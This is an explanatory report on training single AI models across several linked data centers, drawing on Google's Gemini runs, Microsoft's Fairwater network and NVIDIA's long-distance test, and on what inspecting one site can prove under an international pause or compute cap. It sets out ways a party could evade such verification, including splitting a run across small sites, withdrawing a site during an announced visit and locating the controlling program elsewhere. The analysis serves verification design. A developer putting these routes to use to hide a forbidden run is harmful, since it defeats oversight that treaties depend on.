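# Training AI Models Across Linked Data Centers, and What Inspecting One Site Can Prove

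## What a training run is and what a site inspection is meant to show

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model, wherever its chips are. For a large model, it uses thousands of specialized chips in data centers for weeks or months. Google, Microsoft and other companies have now publicly described training a single model across several data centers at once, whereas the usual assumption has been that all the chips are in the same place. Researchers have proposed international rules on AI training, and many of the proposals rely on inspectors who visit a site, meaning one data center campus, and judge whether a large run is under way there, though the run may also use chips at other sites.

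The mismatch matters most for a promised pause or a cap on training. Outsiders learn little about whether such a promise is being kept from the absence of a new product, because a model can stay unreleased. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists halts among the rules that a verifier, the outside party that checks compliance, might have to confirm. It also explains that an unchecked promise is fragile because a state that holds back alone may fall behind a rival that only pretends to. If inspectors look at sites one at a time and a run can spread over several, a party could pass every visit and still finish the model. Present practice is also a poor guide to what inspectors would find under a ban. Large runs tend to occupy a few big data centers as long as nobody forbids them, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*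 (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out, but a ban would give a violator a reason to spread the work over more sites.

### How a training run works

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the weights using a very large body of data, mostly text. Software first splits this data into tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. Pretraining usually involves more communication between chips than any later stage.

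*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many chips, breaks the work on a single chip into three steps. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model to predict each next token, then measures the error. In the backward pass, it works back from that error through the model's layers and calculates, for every weight, how much, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would change the error. The list of these numbers is called the gradient. In the optimizer step, the chip uses a fixed rule to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats the three steps with the next batch.

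*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI computing, describes a hypothetical 100-day run on ten gigawatts of chips. The cycle repeats about 1.8 million times, taking a little under five seconds each time. Each cycle starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a developer cannot give the early cycles to one site and the late cycles to another and run them at the same time. The chips can share the work within a cycle.

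The simplest way to share the work of training is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its portion of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, so the copies stay identical. Training is synchronous when all groups must share their gradients at every step before any of them continues. Low-communication training, which Google DeepMind has tested across four regions, relaxes that requirement.

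Data parallelism alone fails for big models, because each copy has to fit in one chip's memory. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model (2025) by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, puts the limit at about 9 billion weights for a single TPU v5p, one of Google's AI chips. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Developers therefore also split one model over many chips, which is called model parallelism. The form that needs the fastest links is tensor parallelism, in which each chip holds a slice of every layer. The chips have to swap partial results within each layer, and the next calculation cannot begin until those results arrive. According to the chapter, tensor parallelism usually stops being worthwhile beyond 8 to 16 chips. Data parallelism tolerates delays better, because a chip can send the gradient for one layer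 while it calculates the gradient for another. Pipeline parallelism, which gives whole layers to different chips, also puts much less load on the network than tensor parallelism, because only the results at the boundaries between chips have to move.

Hence the usual layout. Developers split the model inside a pod, a group of chips with very fast links between them, and use data parallelism from pod to pod. Google trained its first Gemini model this way, as the university tutorial UvA DL Notebooks' *Tensor Parallelism* notes, and Gemini is also the first well-documented case of a run across several sites. The slower links between pods do little harm provided each pod has enough to calculate between exchanges. Calculation time grows with the number of tokens a pod handles per step, while the gradient stays the same size however much text went into it. Calculation takes longer than communication,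 and so can hide it, when

*B* > *C* / *W*

where *B* is the number of tokens per pod per step, *C* the operations per second that one chip performs, and *W* the bytes per second that one chip can send outside its pod. For the TPU v5p, *C* is about 4.46 × 10¹⁴ and *W* about 6.25 × 10⁹, so a pod needs roughly 71,000 tokens per step. That is not much. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million.

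The distance between sites adds relatively little delay. Epoch AI estimates the delay along a 4,800-kilometer fiber network at 24 milliseconds, while a training step takes several seconds. Capacity is the harder requirement. In Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt example, neighboring sites need a connection with about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate it from the hardware:

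size of run = chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

A chip's useful speed is its peak speed times the share of that peak the run achieves, typically 20 to 60 percent. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. An H100 peaks at close to 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 percent of peak, that many chips perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 70 days. The total doesn't depend on where the chips are. If four sites each held a quarter of them, each site would contribute about 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a cap of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would use twice the limit even though each site used only half of it.

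Inference, the use of a trained model to produce outputs, involves only forward passes and does not change the weights. A large model needs many chips, so traffic inside a pod can be heavy, but little more than the customer's text and the model's reply enters or leaves the pod. Copies of the model do not need to exchange data during inference. At every step of synchronous training, however, each copy must send and receive an amount of data comparable to the size of the model. Scher and Thiergart rely on this difference when they propose links with enough bandwidth for inference tokens but not for gradients.

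The difference between training and inference traffic is not always clear. Images and video make inference traffic heavier. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, chips spend much of their time generating answers for the model to learn from. Epoch AI considers this work easier to spread across sites than pretraining. A site that only generated answers for a training run elsewhere would receive new weights from time to time, but its traffic might otherwise look much like that of a site serving customers.

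### Why developers spread a run over several sites

Electric power is the main reason to split training across several sites. Epoch AI cites projections of ten-gigawatt training clusters by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some sites could readily take one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Several smaller sites can use spare capacity at existing power plants, and utilities often prefer smaller customers because they fear building for demand that then disappears. Epoch AI's later article *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the alternative as splitting one massive run into ten blocks of a gigawatt each.

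Land is a lesser constraint, though a campus of several gigawatts needs a lot of it. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the size of such campuses to half of Manhattan. A developer that already has chips in data centers in several places can also link them to enlarge a run without waiting for a new campus.

Spreading a training run across sites appears to add little cost or time. Epoch AI sketched a network of 23 sites whose fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Using the network would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Epoch AI also lists drawbacks, including more points of failure, harder engineering, and the need for permits to run cables across state lines. It expected companies to use a single campus where they could and to spread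 a run out when no one place had enough power. Commercial developers could therefore end up with a run that no single site contains, even if they have no wish to hide anything.

### What an inspection could support

Site-by-site verification means checking each facility separately and judging its compliance by what inspectors find there. It assumes that a training run larger than the rules allow must take place entirely or almost entirely at one site. If so, a verifier can rule out every site with too few chips for such a run and study the others one by one. Scher and Thiergart also rule out sites this way in their own scheme, but they immediately caution that several facilities with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. They conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

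Site inspection also depends on an inspector being able to recognize training on sight, or at least from the records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list what inspectors could examine, including chip identifiers, total computing power, logs of chip activity and records of training runs. Inspectors can count the chips to establish what a site could do, but they would probably need chips that keep activity logs to find out what it is doing, the paper's authors think, and an operator might doctor the logs.

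An inspector with good access can most easily show that a training run is under way at the site. One solid piece of evidence can establish this, such as the training code together with logs of the gradient exchanges, so the inspector can leave most of the building unexamined. The inspector still won't know the size of the run, because chips at other sites may be doing the rest of it.

To support the claim that no training run is under way at a site, the inspector has to account for nearly everything the chips there did. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on secure monitoring hardware for AI chips, states that verified claims about all or nearly all significant workloads in a data center can show that no significant violation took place there. That conclusion doesn't extend to other sites. Showing that a run of forbidden size could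 not fit at the site does not rule out that a quarter of such a run is there. To rule that out, the inspector has to show that the chips take no part in any such run, which requires a much closer accounting.

Verifying a pause or a cap takes more than either of these findings about a single site. It requires showing that no forbidden run is under way anywhere, or at least on any chips the party controls. Showing that none of a hundred sites takes part in such a run would be enough if there are no other sites. Showing only that none of them holds a whole run of forbidden size would not, because a run could be split across them. Baker and colleagues address part of this problem by defining a large-scale "cluster" so that it can span many locations, as long as a single entity controls it. They also warn that small violations of different kinds could combine into a large one, and suggest a safety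 margin, such as checking each part against half the overall threshold.

At a declared site, the owner has reported the chips and what they are used for, and the verifier checks whether the report is true and complete. An undeclared site has not been reported, so someone has to find it before it can be inspected. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, and they also count chips hidden inside a known data center as undeclared. In their view, a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected.

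That weakest part may well be the search for hidden sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are fairly optimistic about monitored facilities, partly because inspectors who remain unsure can have the power cut as a last resort. They expect that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity will be the first task to become intractable. They note that Epoch AI, using public sources for its catalog of large data centers, located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A treaty should do better, since Epoch AI was looking for large facilities and nobody was required to declare anything. Because hidden sites are hard to find, several proposals would also register chips from the factory onward instead of relying on spotting buildings. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find facilities above about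 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Four sites with 4,096 H100s each, together enough for the run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above, would all be below that size.

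## Google's Gemini runs across several data centers

The first publicly documented case of multi-site training is Gemini Ultra, the largest model in Google's first Gemini generation. In *Gemini* (2023), the technical report published with the model that December, Google's Gemini Team said it had trained Ultra on a large fleet of TPU v4 chips in multiple data centers. Google had trained its previous flagship, PaLM 2, in a single facility, according to the data center trade publication DCD.

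### The published design

Google installs TPU v4 chips in pods of 4,096. To train Gemini Ultra, it combined pods in different data centers into one synchronous run, with model parallelism inside each pod and data parallelism between pods. According to the *Gemini* report, the gradients traveled over Google's own network, which was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training. Google therefore did not need the low-communication training that Google DeepMind has since tested across four regions.

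The layout reflects how much faster chips communicate inside a pod than outside it. In the later TPU v5p, each chip has six links to its neighbors, and each link carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Together, the six links are about a hundred times faster than the 50 gigabits per second that Google Cloud lists for each chip's traffic outside the pod.

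Google gave exact numbers for a similar layout when it released Gemma, a family of smaller open models. According to *Gemma* (2024), Google trained a model with 7 billion weights on 16 pods of 256 chips each. Each pod held 16 copies of the model, with every copy split over 16 chips, for 256 copies in all. The pods combined their results over the data center network. Nothing suggests that the pods were at different sites, but the arithmetic would be the same if half of them had been in another state.

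Pathways, Google's software for running a single job on many thousands of chips, lets one Python process control the whole training run across data centers. A compiler divides the calculation among the chips in advance and schedules their gradient exchanges to overlap with the calculation as much as possible. The Gemini Team reported very little variation in step time.

Google repeated the approach on larger hardware for the next well-documented run. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training over multiple pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in multiple data centers, using Pathways. Jouppi and colleagues put the peak speed of such a pod at 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, almost four times that of a TPU v4 pod. At 40 percent of peak, one pod performs about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Two pods training one model together would therefore exceed a cap of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that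 time, while a single pod would not.

The chips in the Gemini 2.5 run spent 93.4 percent of the time calculating. The Gemini Team attributes the rest to reorganizing the run after failures and to rare cases when that reorganization did not work. Jouppi and colleagues compare the 93.4 percent with 97 percent for Gemini 1.0, but the older figure counts only useful new steps. About 4.5 percent of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run were replays or rollbacks, and excluding them lowers its figure to about 89 percent. The Gemini Team does not list waiting for a distant data center among the causes of lost time, but short waits within a step might not show up in these numbers.

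"Multiple data centers" could also mean several buildings on one campus. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, clarified this for Gemini Ultra when he told DCD that Google had trained it across "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Google does not seem to have been as explicit about Gemini 2.5.

Later documents add little about actual runs. The hardware paragraph of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, mentions only that training can use multiple TPU devices. In June 2026, Jouppi and colleagues still used Gemini 2.5 as their example. In July 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company was training Gemini 4 and that the next generation of models would need "much larger base models" (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). Larger models have larger gradients, so a synchronous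 run would have to move more data between sites at every step.

Google has said more about what its equipment can do. It can now connect 134,000 of its TPU 8t chips in one data center and more than a million across multiple sites, according to Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*. A million chips would fill at least eight data centers of that size. Google has not said that it has trained a model on that many chips. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) explain in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* that the motive is again the shortage of power and space at a single data center. Vahdat and Lohmeyer call the multi-site arrangement a "training cluster". A treaty that capped the size of a cluster but defined a cluster as chips in one place would not cover the full arrangement, which supports the broader definition that Baker and colleagues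 use.

### What Google has not published

Google has never published how many chips a Gemini run used, how many sites took part, how far apart they were or how much of the work each one did. It withholds at least the number of sites deliberately. "We don't disclose exactly the details of how many locations", Kurian told DCD.

The Gemini Ultra training run used 12 to 19 pods, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips, according to an outside estimate that Google has not confirmed. Even an exact pod count would not show how many sites were used, because one site can hold several pods.

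More is known about where Google could run such a job. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes three Google campuses about 15 miles from each other around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Google was adding high-capacity fiber between them, and the analysts expected the four to form a training cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026. The analysis also describes a similar group of three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. None of this establishes which models Google trained at these campuses.

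A verifier should not assume that the sites in a synchronous run are close together. Patel and colleagues think the 43.2-millisecond round trip between the US coasts would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training, but that seems too pessimistic when each training step lasts several seconds. The delay would matter more if each exchange required many round trips in sequence.

### One training step across two sites

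Suppose that a developer trains a model with one trillion weights at two sites, A and B, which have the same number of chips. A synchronous step would go as follows:

1. The controlling program starts the step at both sites. Their copies of the model are identical, but each site receives a different half of the batch.
2. The chips at each site run the forward and backward passes. They add up their gradients over the local network, which leaves one combined gradient per site.
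3. A sends its gradient to B, and B sends its own to A. Both can start with the model's last layers before the backward pass has finished.
4. Each site averages the two gradients and applies the same update. The copies are identical again.
5. The next step begins. If A finished its calculation early, it has had to wait for B.

If the gradient takes up 2 bytes per weight, the amount of data that each site sends per step is

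10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

With a step of ten seconds, the average rate is

2 terabytes / 10 seconds = 200 gigabytes per second in each direction

That is 1.6 terabits per second, which four 400-gigabit optical channels could carry. The training run in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt example needs far more capacity because it is much larger.

Google has not published the size of its large Gemini models or the length of their steps, so the trillion weights and ten seconds in this calculation are only round numbers. Halving the step to five seconds or using 4 bytes per number would double the rate, while compression would reduce it. The average also understates the speed that the link needs. Gradients become available only during the backward pass, which takes up roughly two-thirds of each step's computation, so the link would have to carry about 300 gigabytes per second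 to finish on time. Real traffic is also uneven. Siman-Tov and Singh describe bursts inside Google's data centers that last less than a millisecond and fill a link completely. The calculation also leaves out training data, backup copies of the weights and the controlling program's own messages.

The Gemini 2.5 models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. This normally does little to reduce the traffic between sites, because different tokens use different weights, and the millions of tokens in a batch together produce gradients for nearly the whole model. The sites have to exchange all of these gradients.

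### What one site would give away

We can only infer what an inspector could learn from one of these runs, because Google did not design them for inspection. Three features of the design would help an inspector.

Each site holds at least one full copy of the model. An inspector who could read the chips' memory would find a complete set of weights that changed at every training step, which does not happen in inference. A site without a full copy could still be part of a training run, because a developer could place different layers at different sites, or store only part of the weights at each site and fetch the rest when needed. Both options would require more communication or more engineering than Google's layout.

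The sites also work in lockstep, so chip activity at one site would rise and fall in time with data arriving from outside. Delays spread for the same reason. Patel and colleagues note that a single chip running 10 percent slow can slow the entire run by 10 percent, and Google Cloud warns that one stalled machine can stop a synchronous job. Unexplained pauses at one site that coincided with late data from another would be good evidence of a shared run.

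The training traffic is heavy and regular, with about as much data leaving the site as entering it. As plain text, 200 gigabytes per second would be some 50 billion tokens per second, which is hard to explain as chatbot replies. The traffic might be harder to pick out in practice, because Google's Jupiter network, which connects sites for very large runs, also gives chips access to storage and general-purpose computers. An inspector who measured only the total flow through Jupiter would see gradients mixed with this other traffic.

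An inspector at one site can therefore tell that it belongs to a larger run, but not how large that run is, because the size of the gradient depends on the model and not on the number of chips that calculate it. Suppose an inspector finds one TPU v5p pod at site A exchanging 200 gigabytes per second with the outside. If site B also has one pod, the two perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If B has nine pods, the total is about 1.4 × 10²⁶, five times as much. The traffic at A is the same in both cases as long as each step takes the same time, because the extra pods only let B process more text per step.

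Adding sites changes the traffic surprisingly little. In one common way of combining gradients, each of *S* sites sends

2 × (*S* − 1) / *S*

times the size of the gradient at every step. In the example, that is 200 gigabytes per second for two sites and 300 for four, and it never reaches 400 however many sites join. If the sites instead sent their gradients to a central one and received the average back, each outer site would send 200 gigabytes per second regardless of how many others there were. An inspector who did not know the method could not work back from the traffic to the number of sites.

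Even repeating the calculation would leave the same gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could re-run parts of the declared work in a data center that both parties trust and compare the results. Google's methods show that exact repetition is practical in a large run. During Gemini 2.5 training, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements to look for chips that had silently made errors. It repeated about 0.25 percent of all steps, and about 6 percent of these repeats uncovered a real hardware fault. With the right weights and data, a verifier could in principle recalculate site A's gradient and find that it did not account for the update that A's chips applied. The difference would be the contribution from elsewhere, combined into one set of a trillion numbers that would not reveal whether one pod or nine had produced it.

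The best evidence of the run's full size would probably be in the controlling program. The Gemini Team describes Pathways as giving a single program "a global view of the system state", so that program must keep track of every chip in the run. It could run at any of the sites, or at a location with no AI chips, and Google has not said where it ran for Gemini. Inspectors who visited every site but one could miss it. They would also have to verify that the list of chips they were shown was the one the program used.

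### When part of a run drops out

In a synchronous run, every chip waits for every other, so one failure can hold up the whole run. Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Google relies on data parallelism to recover, because if one copy of the model is lost, the others still have all the weights. For Gemini 1.0, Google kept redundant copies of the run's current state in the chips' memory and recovered from an intact one instead of reloading a saved version from storage. The share of time spent on useful new steps rose from 85 to 97 percent in its largest run.

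With Gemini 2.5, Google went further and let training continue while the failed part was out of action. The software divided the chips into groups called slices. After a local failure, the software dropped the affected slice and reorganized the run around the rest, which took tens of seconds. Otherwise, the whole run would have waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines. Training continued at about 97 percent of its normal speed until the slice recovered. If speed falls in proportion to the number of chips, a slice held around 3 percent of the run's chips, but the Gemini Team does not state how many that was.

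The *Gemini 2.5* report covers only local failures, and Google has not described a run that lost an entire site, but the same method should work in principle. If four equal sites shared a run and one lost power, the other three would each still have a complete copy of the model and could continue at about three-quarters of the speed. The software would have to handle a much larger loss than one slice, and if the controlling program had been at the lost site, the developer would have to restart it elsewhere. Kurian gave resilience as a reason for spreading training out, in case one location "has power issues or other things".

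A verifier therefore can't count on stopping a forbidden run by shutting down one site. The developer trains more slowly but loses no progress, because the model remains at every other site that holds a full copy.

A developer with notice of a visit could also deliberately withdraw the site from the run, delete the weights and have the chips serve customers while the inspectors were there. The other sites would keep training. If the site had a quarter of the chips and left a 100-day run for two days, the developer would lose the equivalent of half a day of training. The site would then need a fresh copy of the weights. In the trillion-weight example, that is 2 terabytes, which would take ten seconds to send at 200 gigabytes per second. The optimizer's records are several times larger and might add another minute. An announced visit would therefore be weak evidence about what the chips did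 the week before, unless the verifier also had trustworthy records of that week.

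## Microsoft's Fairwater network

Microsoft has disclosed where its Fairwater data centers are, how it connects them and who uses them. It has also built a network for training one model at sites hundreds of miles apart, but its announcements do not name a model that anyone has trained that way. Google, by contrast, has named models that it trained across several data centers but has not said which sites it used.

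### The sites and the fiber

The Fairwater site near Atlanta, Georgia, began operating in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* described a direct connection to the first Fairwater site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, over a dedicated fiber network called the AI WAN (wide area network). The sites are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to the technology news outlet GeekWire. Microsoft said it had to spread the work across sites because land and power were in limited supply. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft cloud infrastructure manager, described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

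The Wisconsin site had little to connect at the time. Microsoft (2026) announced the completion of the first Wisconsin facility on June 23, 2026, and said the facility's equipment started up in April. A large run across both Fairwater sites was therefore hardly possible before the spring of 2026. Atlanta could have shared a job with older machines, since Microsoft's *Infinite scale* also mentions connections to earlier AI supercomputers.

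Microsoft is expanding both ends of the link. It expects to complete a second Wisconsin facility, next to the first, in 2028. *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026) reports that the village board had approved up to 15 data centers there. *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reports that in October village planners supported a change to fewer buildings with a larger total floor area, over 5.8 million square feet. Microsoft was already building another data center near Atlanta, Fairwater 4, in November 2025. Converge Digest also lists planned sites in Narvik, Norway, and Loughton, England, that will join the AI WAN. It describes the network as linking more than 400 data centers, but that looks like the size of Microsoft's whole cloud business, and most of those buildings probably could not contribute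 much to a large training run.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the Atlanta site had computing power equivalent to 769,000 H100 chips in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the Wisconsin site at 446,000, rising to 4.5 million by the second quarter of 2028. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that Wisconsin was now home to the world's most powerful supercomputer, which seems inconsistent with these estimates, since they put Atlanta ahead. But the estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

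Microsoft also reported adding 120,000 miles of fiber in a year, partly by repurposing cables that it already owned. This figure gives little idea of how many routes or sites the network has, because network operators usually count every strand in a cable separately. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume cables with 288 strands, and one such cable between Atlanta and Wisconsin would count as about 200,000 fiber miles. Microsoft's spending does suggest a large effort. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers.

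### Rack, site and AI WAN

Chips at a Fairwater site communicate at very different speeds depending on how far apart they are:

| Layer | What it connects | Stated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | Up to 72 chips in one cabinet | 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip |
| Site | Hundreds of thousands of chips | 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second for each chip |
| AI WAN | Sites in different states | Up to 400 terabits per second, shared by all the chips |

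The AI WAN figure comes from a May 2025 speech by Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud and AI business. Glenn Lockwood quotes the speech in his notes on supercomputing. Guthrie did not make clear whether the figure applies to a single route or the whole network.

Each chip's share of the bandwidth is small either way. Guthrie would not say how many racks Atlanta has when he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a tour for the November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. But Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 636 megawatts, and Microsoft says a rack draws about 140 kilowatts. That implies about 4,500 racks, or about 330,000 chips. If all of them shared 400 terabits per second, each would have 1.2 gigabits per second, about 1/650 of what it has inside the site.

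The network's layers match the ways of dividing up a model. Tensor parallelism belongs inside a rack. Suppose a model has 100 layers and its chips have to swap partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each of these 400 swaps has to finish before the calculation can continue. Between Atlanta and Wisconsin, the signals' travel time alone would total more than two seconds, and the chips would have to repeat the whole sequence for each portion of the batch. Data parallelism needs only one combined exchange per step. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described this arrangement on the tour, with model parallelism on the campus and the AI WAN combining the sites in one training job.

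The network also has a regional level between the site network and the AI WAN. Guthrie told Patel that a one-petabit network would connect Fairwater 4 to the existing Atlanta data center. If he meant one petabit per second, the link would have two and a half times the stated capacity of the AI WAN. The two data centers could therefore be parts of one very closely connected machine, even if an inspector treated them as separate sites.

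### Delay

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. Seven hundred miles is about 1,127 kilometers, so the shortest possible delay between the sites in one direction is

1,127 km / 200,000 km per second = 0.0056 seconds = 5.6 milliseconds

A round trip between the Fairwater sites takes at least 11 milliseconds, and longer in practice, because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. The chip maker NVIDIA measured 21 milliseconds for a round trip between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are about 1,000 kilometers apart. That is roughly twice the minimum for that distance. At the same ratio, a round trip between the Fairwater sites would take about 24 milliseconds, or a quarter of 1 percent of a ten-second training step. Even a method that needed ten round trips in a row would add only 2.4 percent to the step.

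Delays still matter to Microsoft because one slow part of a synchronous run leaves the rest idle, as Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, pointed out. But a link of this length adds a fairly small and constant delay to each step. Congestion and broken connections are probably bigger problems, and a dedicated network helps with both.

### Capacity

The AI WAN's stated capacity of 400 terabits per second is far more than a model with a trillion weights needs. In the example of a ten-second step, each of two sites had to send an average of 1.6 terabits per second, or 0.4 percent of that capacity. The full capacity would carry 500 terabytes in ten seconds, enough for the gradient of a model with 250 trillion weights at 2 bytes each. Microsoft's statement that the Fairwater network should support models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters" (weights) is therefore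 at least arithmetically plausible, provided the full capacity is available between the two sites.

The ten-gigawatt run in Epoch AI's 2025 study is a harder case. Epoch AI placed 23 hypothetical sites beside gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and joined them in a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as the largest run known at the time.

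The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights. At 2 bytes (16 bits) each, its gradient is

72 × 10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits = 1.15 petabits

Each site processes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power, then passes pieces of the gradient around the ring in both directions. Over a full exchange, each link carries about one gradient's worth of data each way. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to take at most 5 percent of the calculation time, or about a quarter of a second per step. With links of 6 petabits per second, sending the data takes about 190 milliseconds and the distance between sites adds 24 milliseconds, so the exchange just meets the target. Epoch AI pessimistically assumes that the chips do nothing else during the exchange.

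Six petabits per second is 15 times the AI WAN's stated capacity of 400 terabits per second. At that capacity, the same exchange would take 2.9 seconds. If the chips waited for it, each 4.8-second step would take 60 percent longer. If they sent the gradient during the backward pass, which lasts about 3.2 seconds, they could avoid nearly all of the delay, but with almost no time to spare. So even the present network might support a synchronous run far larger than any a company has described, though at a somewhat lower speed.

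Microsoft could raise the AI WAN's capacity above 400 terabits per second if it has spare fiber strands on the route, by installing equipment at the ends and along the way. Epoch AI assumes that a pair of strands can carry 51 terabits per second with standard equipment, so the stated capacity would take up eight pairs. Epoch AI's 6-petabit link needs about 120 pairs, which would fit in a single 288-strand cable. An inspector who had approved the link because it was too slow for a forbidden training run would have to keep checking the equipment.

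Epoch AI chose only a couple of dozen sites because very small ones bring a developer little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them". If the same 10 gigawatts were spread evenly over 1,000 sites, each would have 10 megawatts, about the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to begin missing data centers. Epoch AI notes that so many sites would need different methods of exchanging data. A violator planning a much smaller training run would need far fewer sites to keep each one that small.

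Not everyone thinks synchronous training works over such distances. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes it as infeasible when groups of chips are connected by long, low-capacity links, and proposes special hardware at the edge of the network to reduce the traffic. The disagreement seems to be mostly about capacity. Epoch AI would agree about ordinary internet connections, since it calculates that in one second a 10-gigabit-per-second business line could send the gradient of a model with only about 560 million weights. A company that can pay for dedicated fiber does not face that limit.

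The proposed hardware would also affect what an inspector could learn from a site's incoming traffic. Each site would receive a single stream, in which the hardware had already added together the streams from all the other sites, instead of a separate stream from each. The incoming traffic would then be much the same whether the run used three sites or ten.

### NVIDIA's long-distance test

In 2025, NVIDIA reported training Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 chips in one Chicago data center, and then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn. The split run kept more than 96 percent of the single-site speed, with the chips achieving 49 percent of their peak speed instead of 51 percent.

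NVIDIA reduced the long-distance traffic with a three-stage exchange. The chips in each data center first add up their gradients, leaving each chip with the local total for one slice of the model. The software then sends each slice across the long-distance link and combines it with the matching slice from the other data center. Finally, the chips share the combined slices within each data center. The software also sends the data in chunks so that the exchange overlaps with the calculation.

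The test is good evidence that 1,000 kilometers, which is close to the distance between the Fairwater sites, is not in itself an obstacle. It is weaker evidence about a run at Fairwater's scale, because the Atlanta site alone probably has about 100 times as many chips as the test used, and failures and uneven speeds cause far more trouble with that many. NVIDIA also did not publish the link's capacity. It measured speed, so the result does not show that anyone has completed a leading model this way.

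For a verifier, a 4 percent loss is still discouraging. Putting half of the chips in another state would add about four days to a 100-day run. That is a short delay for a developer that wants each site to look half as large, and an ordinary company might accept it just to get enough power.

### Which models have used several sites

OpenAI, the main outside user of Microsoft's AI data centers, has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who explained that no single cluster had enough computing power for the run and said, "We had to go to multicluster training." OpenAI could not reuse GPT-4's training software unchanged, partly because it had to change how it tracked the run's state.

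However, two clusters can be in neighboring buildings at the same site, and Tootoonchian did not say how far apart OpenAI's were. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such runs, uses GPT-4.5 as its example of a single company coordinating many computing sites, which is a stronger claim than Tootoonchian's remark supports. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, eight months before the Atlanta site opened, so the model can't be evidence of training across the two Fairwater sites.

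A paper that Lockwood attributes to OpenAI, on stabilizing the power use of AI data centers, mentions synchronous jobs that fill most of a data center "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". This suggests its authors were familiar with such jobs. But a grid can cover half a continent, so the quoted passage doesn't show how far apart the data centers are, and it doesn't identify a model.

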